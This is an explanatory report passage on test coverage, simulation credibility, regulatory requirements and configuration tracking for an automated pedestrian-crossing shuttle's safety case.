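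overall coverage = α × weighted average of single-dimension coverage + (1 − α) × pairwise coverage.

A single score makes test sets easier to compare, but it depends on the weights. For the five most common combinations in the shuttle example, the score is 77% if α is 0.5 and 85% if α is 0.9. Someone also has to decide which bins are admissible, and declaring an untested bin impossible raises the score without any new tests.

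Some measures with "coverage" in their names do not describe tests. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) defines an "ODD Coverage Score" that rates methods for generating scenarios on six aspects, such as the types of road and whether pedestrians and cyclists appear. A method could score 100 even if the developer using it has not run any tests.

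A useful statement of coverage therefore names the measure and gives the number of runs behind it. "The tests cover 100% of conditions" is true of the shuttle's report if the conditions are the four combinations of light and weather. "The tests cover all four combinations of light and weather, with between 6 and 930 runs in each" is also true, and it shows the reader that some of the evidence is thin. Neither statement shows whether the shuttle passed, because failed tests also count towards coverage.

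Deciding how much coverage is enough is much harder. Hodge and colleagues note that the York guidance on autonomous systems encourages testing based on scenario coverage but offers little advice on how to do it. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that the usual methods of choosing parameters provide no systematic way to determine meaningful coverage. Meeting the shuttle's limit separately in all 16 combinations would take 47,920 clean encounters, and each further two-valued condition would double that number. According to *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Amersbach and Winner found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed statistically and the number that computers can feasibly run.

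### Situations nobody has listed

All of these measures compare the tests with a list, and the list is never complete. ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended function, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Hodge and colleagues describe verification as concentrating on the known hazardous scenarios and validation on the unknown ones. For the shuttle, a child behind a parked van is a known hazard. Before anyone wrote it down, an unknown one might have been a person pushing a wardrobe on a trolley, whom the detector takes for a parked vehicle.

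A developer can still estimate how much is missing from the list, by looking at how often new things turn up. Suppose that cameras at the town's crossings log 10,000 encounters, and that staff sort them into scenario types and find 150 types that occur exactly once. An estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next encounter belongs to a type not yet in the log:

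chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / encounters logged = 150 / 10,000 = 1.5%.

This works because each encounter in the log can be treated as a new one and compared with the other 9,999. For 150 of the 10,000 encounters, the type does not appear among the others, so 1.5% of the encounters would have been of a type not seen before.

At 2,000 encounters a day, 1.5% is 30 encounters of unlisted types. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't distinguish hazardous encounters from harmless ones. But if the shuttle fails in 1 in 15 of the 30, it has two failures a day, the most its limit allows, even if it never fails in a familiar situation. To test the shuttle in these encounters, the developer can freeze the release and the list of types, continue logging, and reconstruct in the simulator each encounter that doesn't fit the list. If the shuttle gives way safely in 44 of these in a row, its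 failure rate in unfamiliar encounters is below 1 in 15 at 95% confidence.

The estimate depends on how finely staff define the types. If they also record the colour of each pedestrian's coat, far more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If they record only light and weather, it will probably fall to zero, even though the street is just as unpredictable. The developer should therefore settle the definitions before sorting the log, and distinguish types only by differences that could plausibly affect the shuttle.

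The log must also resemble future service. At the service's usual rate, 10,000 encounters take five days, and five dry days in June will include no wet nights and no schoolchildren in winter coats. Repeated events can also make a rare type of encounter look common. One removal firm might cross with its trolleys eight times in a morning, and that type of encounter might not occur again for a year.

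A chart of new types per 1,000 encounters helps reveal such problems. In this example, the latest thousand should have added about 15 new types. If the rate jumps when the schools reopen or the Christmas market opens, the earlier log did not represent those weeks, and the developer needs to extend it before relying on the estimate.

Public-road testing can also reveal unlisted situations, but it is slow. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes such driving as necessary but not effective at covering rare incidents, so developers also construct critical scenarios. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation can show that a system responds well to conditions that engineers already know can trigger a failure, but it is less suited to arguing that the system will withstand unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. Even a large number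 of constructed scenarios therefore can't replace testing on real roads.

### What generated scenarios add

Language models have made scenarios much easier to produce. Hodge and colleagues built a system that runs on a laptop and generates tests for autonomous systems. A language model receives the requirements and descriptions of the system and its environment, and writes a scenario as structured text. A second, independent model critiques the scenario so that the first can refine it. A simulator then runs the scenario and returns measurements. Depending on the results, the system either writes variations on a scenario that exposed a weakness or tries something different. Afterwards, it groups the results to identify what triggered the failures. Hodge and colleagues report that, in simulation, the system found more edge cases (rare situations at the boundaries of the ODD) and more hazards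 than the baseline methods.

Language models are useful for generating test scenarios because other methods have limitations. According to Hodge and colleagues, random sampling does not target rare cases, reinforcement learning needs long training and a carefully specified reward, and some methods depend on crash reports. A language model already has some general knowledge about what happens on streets and might generate rare cases on its own. Regulators are also starting to accept synthetic tests. *SevDiff* (2026), which presents a method for generating dangerous trajectories, reports that the Chinese standard GB/T 47025-2026 formally recognises synthetic scenarios as part of the national approval process.

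The number of generated scenarios does not measure coverage, because a generator can produce 10,000 versions of a child behind a parked van that differ only in the van. Its output also can't supply the exposure weights, because it doesn't reliably reflect how often each situation occurs in this town. Scenarios found by searching for failures will produce failures more often than normal service does, so 50 failures in 1,000 such scenarios do not imply a failure rate of 5%.

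Even the Good-Turing estimate is misleading if the developer applies it to generated scenarios. Suppose the 10,000 generated scenarios belong to 200 types, only two of which appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next generated scenario will be of a new type is then 0.02%. The generator has produced nearly all the types it is likely to produce, but the estimate doesn't measure how likely the system is to meet a new type in the town.

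A fairer test compares the generated types with a log of real encounters that the generator has not seen. Suppose the generator produced 90 of the 150 types that appear once in the town's log. That leaves 60 of the 10,000 logged encounters whose type appears neither elsewhere in the log nor among the generated scenarios. Adding the generated types to the list therefore lowers the estimated chance that the next real encounter will be of an unlisted type from 1.5% to 0.6%, or from 30 encounters a day to 12. The developer must still run the added scenarios, and show that the simulator represents them well enough, before they count as evidence about the shuttle.

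### Test data for learned components

The shuttle's pedestrian detector has its own test record, which consists of photographs rather than encounters, and the same questions apply. The University of York's 2021 guidance on assuring machine-learning components, known as AMLAS, asks developers to set requirements for their data under four headings:

- Relevance, in AMLAS's sense, means that the data match the setting in which the component will operate. Photographs taken from a pedestrian's eye level are a poor match for a camera on the shuttle's roof.
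- Completeness means that the data include the whole range of each measurable dimension of that setting, such as light, rain, distance and how much of the pedestrian is visible.
- Accuracy concerns errors of measurement and labelling. If the people who label the photographs overlook a pedestrian in dark clothing, the test will count the detector as correct when it overlooks the same person.
- Balance concerns how many examples of each kind the data contain.

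Completeness corresponds to testing every value or combination, and balance to the number of runs for each. A high average score can hide a lack of balance. Suppose that the detector finds the pedestrian in 19,870 of 20,000 test photographs, a score of 99.4%. Only 40 of the photographs come from wet nights, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 30 of them, but those misses lower the score by only 0.15 percentage points. Hodge and colleagues also criticize average scores on fixed data sets, which they think hide local failures.

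Collecting photographs in the proportions found in service would raise the number taken on wet nights to 400. The developer might reasonably want several thousand, since the detector performs poorly in these conditions. It should then report the result for each condition separately, and weight the results by exposure before quoting an average. It also has to count independent examples, because forty consecutive frames of one woman with an umbrella provide far less evidence than forty separate photographs.

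AMLAS also separates development data from the data used for final verification, and keeps the verification data away from the development team. Otherwise the engineers could tune the detector to those particular photographs. The same precaution makes sense for driving scenarios, because a developer who repeatedly fixes the shuttle against the same 1,200 encounters will improve how it handles those encounters, but not necessarily others.

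The labels in a dataset limit what anyone can check. If nobody recorded whether a pedestrian was using a wheelchair, the developer can't say how many wheelchair users the data include or how often the detector missed them. A coverage report based on the existing labels would show no gap.

### What UN Regulation 185 requires

The UN's new regulation on automated driving, number 185, makes coverage an explicit part of the safety case. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. (Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so its quotations deserve more weight than its commentary.) They place four main demands on the evidence:

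- The manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios, and show that they include normal driving, critical situations and system failures.
- The verification and validation plans must explain how the selected scenarios "provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries". They must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that judgement.
- Assessors must check whether the virtual, track and real-world tests together provide enough coverage to support the claims in the safety case.
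- The evidence must give reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions and events in the intended area of operation, including conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD.

An annex adds that manufacturers can measure coverage both by the scenarios used in the tests and by the driving abilities the system demonstrates in them. If the pedestrian in a wet-night test turns back before the shuttle has to brake, the test still covers wet nights, but the shuttle has not demonstrated that it can give way.

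None of the quoted paragraphs sets a coverage figure or specifies which measure to use. A manufacturer could apparently propose 100% of pairs or 92% of exposure, and the assessor would have to decide whether that was reasonable. This is consistent with the meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which describe the regulation as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests. Foretellix's commentary states that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence", but the paragraphs it quotes contain no such rule and include real-world testing in combined coverage.

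Official guidance may narrow the choice. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) is due to be considered for adoption in March 2027. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a contribution to the drafting, proposes judging coverage by the operating environment, the driving ability, the type of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road, and by how these four depend on one another. According to a footnote, none of the four can robustly document coverage alone. For the shuttle, the four might be a wet night, giving way, a pedestrian hidden by a van, and the legal duty to stop at the crossing.

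A companion proposal from the European Commission encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and to justify the total number, but it removes references to statistical methods for assessing sample size. This is partly reasonable, because a formula can't determine which scenarios belong on the list. But without a statistical argument, a manufacturer could justify six runs on wet nights by saying that engineers considered them representative, and an assessor would have little basis for asking for 59 runs.

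Assessors can also run their own tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), another drafting proposal, suggests that they may draw on the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case when choosing scenarios. An assessor who uses only these documents will tend to miss what the manufacturer missed, so it would be wise to take some scenarios from elsewhere, such as local accident reports or an hour spent watching the crossing.

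The assessment rules are still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British paper of September 2026 that found requirements in the regulation with no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. The shuttle's developer would do best to write down its own measure and target before testing, for example at least 59 clean runs in every combination of light and weather, plus a separate set in which snow begins to fall halfway along the route. The developer's current report has too few night runs, in both wet and dry conditions, and no runs in snow.

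## Showing that simulation and track results hold in operation

Suppose the developer adds the missing night-time, wet-weather and snow runs. All of them still take place in a simulator, so the safety case needs a reason to believe that the real shuttle would behave as the simulated one did. Researchers call the difference between the two the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains two ways it can mislead testers. They gain false confidence when the simulator is easier than the street, because real failures don't appear in it, and they get false alarms when it is harder, which leaves engineers looking for faults that the vehicle doesn't have. False alarms waste money, but only false confidence can make the claim about crossings look true when it isn't.

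### Sixty matching pairs

To check the simulation results, the developer repeats 60 of the simulated encounters with the real shuttle on a closed track, using a pedestrian dummy. The developer picks the encounters at random, in the proportions found in service. The shuttle gives way safely every time, as it did in the simulator.

Let q be the chance that the simulator passes an encounter that the real shuttle would fail. The zero-failure formula gives

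(1 − q)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

Every real failure is either one that the simulator also reports or one that it wrongly passes, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + q.

The 1,200 failure-free runs bound the simulated failure rate at 0.25%. But q could be as high as 4.9%, nearly 50 times the limit of 0.1%.

So far the simulator has added nothing, because 60 track encounters without a failure would bound the failure rate at 4.9% on their own. Bringing q down to 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 matching pairs, and by then the developer would have tested the claim on the track and wouldn't need the simulator. Counting random pairs therefore can't justify replacing track tests with simulation, and the developer needs some further reason to trust the simulator.

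Pairs in which the shuttle always passes are also a problem, because a broken simulator that reported a pass every time would have agreed with the track 60 times out of 60.

### Experiments that ran the same test both ways

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a model car around indoor courses with obstacles and repeated the courses in simulation. They also tried two mixtures of real and simulated testing. In one, the real car moved but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the other, they added virtual objects to the real sensor data. They tested a modular driving system, which found obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path, and an end-to-end system, which turned camera images directly into driving commands. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

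| System and course | Failures in simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, mixed sensor data | Real car, real sensor data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each system, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
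| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Someone who tested only on the easy course would have seen perfect agreement between the simulator and the real car, as the shuttle's developer did. On the hard course, the simulator missed failures in one system and predicted failures in the other that did not occur in the real car. Comparing total failures would have hidden this, because across both systems the simulator recorded 5 in 13 runs and the real car recorded 4, although the two disagreed in 9 of the 13 runs.

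The researchers also traced the modular system's failures to simulated sensor data that was too clean. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight hard runs in both simulation and reality. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far for the same throttle setting, but correcting its movement alone would not have fixed the results. The experiment used a small car indoors, with three to eight runs per case, so the percentages won't carry over to a full-size shuttle, though the warning about easy courses probably will.

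A simulator can also be accurate for one quantity and inaccurate for another. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated stunts, such as J-turns, with stunts by a real vehicle. Measures of the path's shape transferred directly to the real vehicle, but measures of how fast it turned transferred only after a correction for speed, since the real vehicle peaked at 5.6 metres per second and the simulated one at 12.8. The simulated suspension also appeared too stiff. A similar error in the shuttle's simulator could understate how far the nose dips under braking, and so how far the camera's view shifts.

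The shuttle's developer will find little published evidence on pedestrians. The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies of the reality gap, of which 132 compare matched simulated and real results. Only 12 address the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and only 8 report pass/fail or disengagement rates. Most measure something that precedes the test outcome, such as how closely a simulated image resembles a photograph, and a closer resemblance doesn't guarantee that the simulated and real tests would have the same outcome.

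### How to assess a simulator's credibility

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to write a simulation handbook that justifies any simulation they use as evidence. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), voluntary guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to do this. It covers the whole toolchain, meaning the simulator and all the models and software it works with.

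The manufacturer must first keep every version of the simulation tool that produced approval data and be able to trace each result to its version and set-up. If the shuttle's developer replaced the pedestrian model after the 800th run, the 60 track pairs would validate only the version used in them, and runs with the other version would need a separate justification. The manufacturer must also document the training of the people who validate and use the tool, because they need to know its limits and recognise an unrealistic result.

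A model fitted to measurements can't be more accurate than the instruments that took them. Ciuffo and colleagues also want manufacturers to validate a model on different scenarios from those they used to calibrate it, just as engineers should test a detector on photographs they didn't use to tune it.

The manufacturer then states what it will use the simulation for. The guidance has four levels: becoming familiar with the system, choosing critical cases for physical tests, replacing part of the physical testing, and replacing all of it. The shuttle's developer cited only simulation for its claim, which puts it at the highest level. The level matters because a simulator may suit one purpose but not another. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, reports that testers likewise judged a simulator's fidelity by its purpose. The tool needs a more thorough assessment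 the more the decision relies on it and the more harm a wrong result could do. The shuttle's simulation needs a full assessment on both counts.

Verification checks that the software correctly solves the equations its designers chose. Engineers can test this by shortening the time step and seeing whether the results change. At 30 km/h the shuttle moves 0.83 metres in a tenth of a second, so a simulator that updates ten times a second could miss what happens across most of the 1-metre clearance in the definition of failure. In a sensitivity analysis, engineers vary each input slightly to find which affect the result most. If a small change in road friction turns passes into failures, the developer needs to measure the friction at the town's crossings carefully.

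Validation compares the simulation with reality, first model by model and then as a whole. The level of detail in the sensor models is crucial. A low-fidelity model takes the positions of pedestrians directly from the virtual world, perhaps removing those hidden from view. It can't miss a pedestrian in dark clothing, so 1,200 clean runs with it would not have tested the shuttle's detector. A medium-fidelity model adds missed and false detections and the effects of weather, and a high-fidelity model simulates the physical signal. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend the highest fidelity for tests in which perception is critical. To validate the vehicle model, they suggest manoeuvres such as braking with the pedal at various positions.

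They validate the assembled toolchain in three stages:

- Engineers replay a recorded drive and compare the simulated sensor data with the real data.
- They replay it again and compare what the perception software detects in each.
- They let the automated system drive in the simulator and compare its behaviour with a real run.

A mismatch at the first stage points to the sensor models or the virtual scenery. If the results first diverge at the last stage, the cause may be the vehicle model or small errors that build up as the system reacts to them.

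The comparison needs a measure and a tolerance, and the wrong measure can hide a dangerous error. Correlation, one of the options in the guidance, ignores a constant difference. If the real shuttle always stops 1.5 metres closer to the pedestrian than the simulated one, the correlation between their stopping positions is 1. The root-mean-square error, √(Σ(simulated − real)² / N), would be 1.5 metres and would reveal the problem. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), which describes a platform that combines virtual and physical testing, uses several measures of how closely trajectories match those from road tests, including correlation and the size of the errors. For the shuttle, a close match in trajectory matters less than whether the real and simulated shuttles both stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian.

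The guidance also describes statistical tests that assume the model is accurate and reject it only if the data clearly contradict that assumption. A developer who collects little data is then more likely to pass, because a test with three track runs will rarely reject anything. It is better to set the largest acceptable difference between the model and reality in advance, and require the data to show that the real difference is smaller.

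Finally, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the results, adds safety margins where needed, and states the conditions in which the tool is valid. If all 60 track pairs had been run in dry daylight, they would validate the simulator for only 930 of the 1,200 runs. The other 270 would be extrapolation, and the developer should not use them as evidence until it has checked the simulator in wet and dark conditions or shown that the underlying physics is the same.

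Ciuffo and colleagues include scales for scoring each part of this work, most of them from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. The scores help a reviewer find weak spots, but they don't convert into a value for q, and averaging them can hide a zero. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises five credibility frameworks for relying largely on what suppliers report about their own models, and for assessing models individually rather than as an assembled system. The three-stage comparison addresses the second criticism if the developer has real drives to compare.

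The UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to show that their track and real-world testing is credible, as well as their simulations, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. An amendment from the same month to the draft of the companion UN text, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and limitations. A UN workshop in May 2026 on virtual testing for vehicle rules more generally listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that still need agreement (GlobalAutoRegs, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, 2026).

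### What tracks and recorded drives leave out

A track test uses a real vehicle, but much of what surrounds the vehicle is artificial. The shuttle also fails if it makes a pedestrian stop or step back, and a dummy on a moving platform doesn't react to the shuttle. So the 60 track encounters covered only part of the definition of failure. To cover the rest, the developer would need footage of real pedestrians reacting to approaching vehicles at the town's crossings.

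The EU regulation requires substitute targets, such as the dummy, to match the real objects in the characteristics that matter for sensing, and a track surface to match the ODD in properties such as friction. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls for a safety case to document the validation of track tools, including targets, obstructions and measuring equipment. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers should compare artificial rain with real rain in both its physical properties and its effect on perception, and not rely on the nominal rainfall rate. Two sprinkler systems could deliver the same amount of water per hour in drops of different sizes, which could affect a laser scanner differently.

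Replayed logs have the opposite strengths. They contain real pedestrians, rain and sensor noise, but nothing in the recording responds to the shuttle. If release 4.2 brakes half a second earlier than the release that recorded the log, every later image shows the crossing from a position the shuttle would not be in. Replayed logs can therefore support claims about what the shuttle detects, but they cannot on their own support claims about whether it gives way.

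### What would close the gap, and what it would cost

The simplest option is to collect more random pairs. At 20 track encounters a day, collecting 2,995 pairs would take about 150 days, and the developer would have to start again if the shuttle changed.

Pairs in which the real shuttle fails are far more informative. Let m be the share of real failures that the simulator misses. The simulator then reports at least the remaining failures, so

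real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate / (1 − m).

Suppose the developer stages 30 encounters in which the real shuttle fails, and the simulator reports a failure in all 30. At 97.5% confidence, m is below 11.6%. About 4,170 clean simulated encounters would then show that the real failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, also at 97.5% confidence, so the two results hold together at 95%. The 30 track encounters and the simulations would support the same claim as 2,995 track encounters.

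The 30 failures must resemble those that would happen in service. A shuttle at its limit fails only once in 1,000 encounters, so the developer would have to provoke failures, for example by moving the dummy out too late or smearing the camera lens. If all 30 involve late braking, they don't show whether the simulator reproduces a missed detection. The developer needs an analysis of how the shuttle could fail, and several examples of each kind of failure.

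Validating the sub-models helps explain why simulated and real results agree, which gives some reason to trust the simulator in scenes that nobody has staged. It requires separate studies of the camera, the brakes and pedestrian behaviour. These studies don't replace checks on the whole toolchain, because even minor inaccuracies in a model can propagate and significantly affect the outcome, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns.

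A margin makes better use of the track data by treating each encounter as a measurement. Suppose that in the 60 track encounters the real shuttle stopped 0.4 metres closer to the dummy than the simulated one on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a standard calculation shows with 95% confidence that at least 999 in 1,000 are below

0.4 + 3.7 × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 metres.

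The developer could then require the simulated shuttle to stop at least 2.5 metres from the pedestrian instead of 1 metre. Some of the 1,200 clean runs would probably fail this stricter rule. The result also assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which 60 measurements can't confirm so far into the tail. Without that assumption, the measurements show only that at most 4.9% of differences exceed the largest one observed, which is the original figure. If the shuttle never detects the pedestrian, it doesn't brake, so a margin based on stopping distances won't help.

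The best plan for the shuttle is probably to combine provoked failures with sub-model checks and a margin, and to keep testing on the track in conditions where the simulator is weakest.

### Confirmatory tests by an authority

An approval authority can run its own tests, called confirmatory tests. Under the EU regulation, approval cannot be based on simulation alone, and the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. For vehicles that may encounter pedestrians, in one of these tests a dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h.

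These tests are too few to establish a failure rate. If the authority stages 20 encounters, a shuttle that fails one encounter in 100 will still pass all 20 about 82% of the time.

They are much better at exposing a bad record. If a tenth of the passes in the developer's report were wrong, 20 encounters chosen at random from it would reveal at least one error 88% of the time. A failure is also stronger evidence than a pass. A shuttle that met its limit would fail at least once in 20 typical encounters only about 2% of the time, so a single failure would be a strong reason to re-examine the claim. That failure would be weaker evidence if the authority had chosen unusually hard cases.

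Proposals for the UN guidance describe a similar role. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of one proposal from the engineering body SAE, confirmatory tests verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, except for real-world tests that can't be repeated exactly. Another SAE proposal would let assessors request variations on the manufacturer's scenarios to check that its evidence is representative. The European Commission expects any tests the authority runs in a simulator to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. This is sensible, but an authority that uses the manufacturer's simulator will also inherit its errors, so at least some of the tests should be physical.

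The authority and the manufacturer may get different results. GlobalAutoRegs describes an August 2026 proposal under which the manufacturer would repeat any test in which the authority found an apparent problem. If the manufacturer got the same result, it would have to develop a remedy and provide evidence for it. If it got a different result, the two sides would discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. For the shuttle, the results might differ because of a wetter track, a different dummy or a different camera setting. The developer should keep the authority's failed result in the safety case until it finds the cause, because a later pass doesn't explain why the shuttle failed.

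## Tying a test record to the configuration it tested

A test result is direct evidence only about the system that produced it. The shuttle's simulation report has "release 4.2" on its cover. Suppose the developer replaces that release shortly before launch with release 4.3, which has a retrained pedestrian detector. The reader of the safety case needs to know exactly which system completed the 1,200 encounters and how much of that record still counts as evidence for release 4.3.

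### What identifies a configuration

The release number covers only part of what affects the result. Each row below includes a change that could alter how the shuttle behaves at a crossing without changing the "release 4.2" on the report's cover.

| Part | What the record should state | A change the release number could hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle | Model, brakes, tyres and load | A different supplier's brake pads |
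| Sensors | Model, position and calibration of each | A workshop refits a camera 5 cm lower |
| Firmware | Version on every sensor and controller | New camera firmware darkens night images |
| Computer | Processor and its other tasks | A slower processor delays every detection |
| Software build | Exact source code and build settings | An engineer rebuilds it with another compiler |
| Model weights | Checksum of the file | Someone retrains the detector and keeps the file name |
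| Maps | Version and date | The town moves a crossing |
| Parameters | Every adjustable value | An engineer makes the shuttle brake less readily, for comfort |
| Operating procedures | Rules for remote support, maintenance and cleaning | One remote operator now supports ten shuttles instead of three |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. The shuttle can write its checksums into the log at the start of each encounter, so nobody has to remember to enter them. Salako and Muhammad similarly suggest that a safety monitor log each decision with the configuration version and the driving conditions. For simulated encounters, the log also needs the versions of the simulator and its models.

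No two shuttles are physically identical, so a claim that required an exact physical match would cover only the tested shuttle on the day of the test. The claim can instead allow a range, such as cameras within 1 cm of their intended position, if the tests or an analysis covered the whole range. Software and model weights must match the tested versions exactly, because even a small change to a file can have a large effect.

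Waymo, for example, approves each configuration only for a stated ODD, set of locations and fleet size. Favarò and colleagues count the base vehicle, the sensors and their firmware, the computers and the driving software as parts of the configuration. They also include how staff work, including remote and roadside assistance, maintenance and depots. Including staff work seems right, since a shuttle that stops in the road and requests help depends on how quickly someone answers.

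*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent's configuration as its model version, its scaffold (the software around the model, including its tools) and its permissions. In the paper, any update restricts the agent to proposing code until engineers have revalidated it.

### Deciding which records survive a change

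When part of a system changes, engineers start with an impact analysis to find the claims and records that depend on that part. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends targeted regression tests after a minor change, to check that what used to work still does. Changes to core behaviour or to the hazards people face may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

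For release 4.3, the developer first compares the two full configurations, because a release described as "new detector" may also contain new firmware. If the detector really is the only difference, the analysis might come out like this:

| Record | What it depends on | After release 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping distances on wet paving, from the brake command | Brakes, tyres, vehicle | Keep |
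| Comparison of simulated and real camera images | Cameras, simulator | Keep |
| Comparison of what the detector finds in those images | Detector, cameras, simulator | Repeat |
| Detector's score on 20,000 photographs | Detector | Repeat |
| 60 encounters on the track | Whole shuttle | Repeat, starting with those that depend most on detection |
| 1,200 simulated encounters | All the driving software | Repeat, or argue for carrying them over |

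When a test is quick to run, the developer should repeat it. If the simulator can get through 2,995 encounters overnight, the developer doesn't need to argue that the old 1,200 still count. Carrying evidence over matters much more for track tests and road mileage, which can take months to collect, and for simulations that run slowly because they include real hardware.

A developer who can repeat only some of the tests has to decide whether the subset is meant to find faults or to estimate the failure rate. Encounters with pedestrians who are wearing dark clothing or half hidden by vans are more likely to expose a fault in a new detector. A random sample of encounters, in the proportions found in service, is better for estimating the failure rate. Because the two samples serve different purposes, the report should keep their results separate.

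Regression tests give weaker assurance than engineers may expect. Suppose the developer reruns 300 randomly chosen old encounters and release 4.3 passes them all. By the zero-failure formula, the change could still have broken up to 1% of encounters, ten times the shuttle's whole allowance. The developer can learn more from the same runs by comparing margins. If, in 40 of the 300 runs, release 4.3 stops 0.5 metres closer to the pedestrian than release 4.2 did, its performance in those encounters has got worse, even though it passed every run.

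### Why retraining is a large change

In conventional software, an engineer can often show that changing one function doesn't affect the others. A neural network's behaviors can't be separated this way, because most of its weights contribute to its response to many different images, and retraining may adjust all of them. Adding photographs of wet nights to the training data may therefore change how the detector responds to a child in daylight.

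An improved average score can hide new failures. On the 20,000 test photographs, the detector in release 4.2 missed 130 pedestrians. Suppose the one in release 4.3 misses only 90. It might have found 80 of the people the old detector missed, and missed 40 whom the old one found. If those 40 are mostly people carrying umbrellas, the shuttle has become more dangerous on rainy days even though its score has improved. The developer should compare the two detectors photograph by photograph and look for a pattern in the new misses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against deploying an update merely because it does better on an average benchmark.

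A better detector can also cause problems elsewhere in the shuttle. If the new network takes a tenth of a second longer to process an image, the shuttle travels another 0.83 metres before it brakes, which uses up most of its 1-metre clearance. The simulated encounters might reveal this delay, but the photographs would not.

### The proven-in-use rules

Car makers had to deal with old evidence long before they had learned components. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, allows a "proven in use" argument, which relies on a component's service history instead of the standard's full development process. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* lists this argument in the same part of the standard as configuration management and change management. These topics belong together because a service history is useful only if someone knows which component it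 belongs to. A worked example in an older guideline from ISO (2012) also includes a definition of the component, its target values and an analysis of changes.

Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, summarises the conditions. The component must have a history, for example from field tests, other vehicle models or another safety-related industry. Its observed incident rate must be below a limit that depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A for the least demanding hazards to D for the most:

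| Level | Highest incident rate | Incident-free hours needed at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million |
| B | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million |
| C | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million |
| D | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion |

The values in the last column come from the zero-failure formula, not from the standard. A million cars each driven an hour a day would reach 3 billion hours in about eight years, so the argument can work for a mass-produced part. The town's shuttles, at 100 hours a day, would need 82 years even for level A. Schildbach also expects the safety goals of highly automated vehicles to generally have high levels, because the person inside may be unable to take control.

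The history must also belong to the same component. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the compiled software and the processor chip should be identical. The paper also says that IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, requires a long record of use, for example a year or more. It notes that these conditions can prevent developers from improving a learned component quickly by retraining it. A developer who retrains the detector every month would never have a year's history for any version.

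*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) derives similar conditions from the mathematics. The usual calculation assumes that failures occur randomly at a constant rate, which is reasonable only if the environment is typical and does not change significantly. Operators must record every failure and all hours of use, including when a unit is out of service. A component with a bug fix usually counts as a different component.

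One of their examples is the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its engineers had reused a navigation subsystem from Ariane 4 and reduced testing because of its good record there, where its software had not caused any losses. Ariane 5 accelerated faster sideways, a number became too large for the software to convert, and both the main and backup computers crashed. An identical component's good record is therefore not enough if the conditions of use have changed, which is a good reason to record the ODD and locations alongside the configuration.

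In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) think it is reasonable to call the requirement for an identical system in identical use too harsh. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record is only a little less relevant. It is hard to work out how much less, and the strict requirement at least stops a developer from estimating this optimistically.

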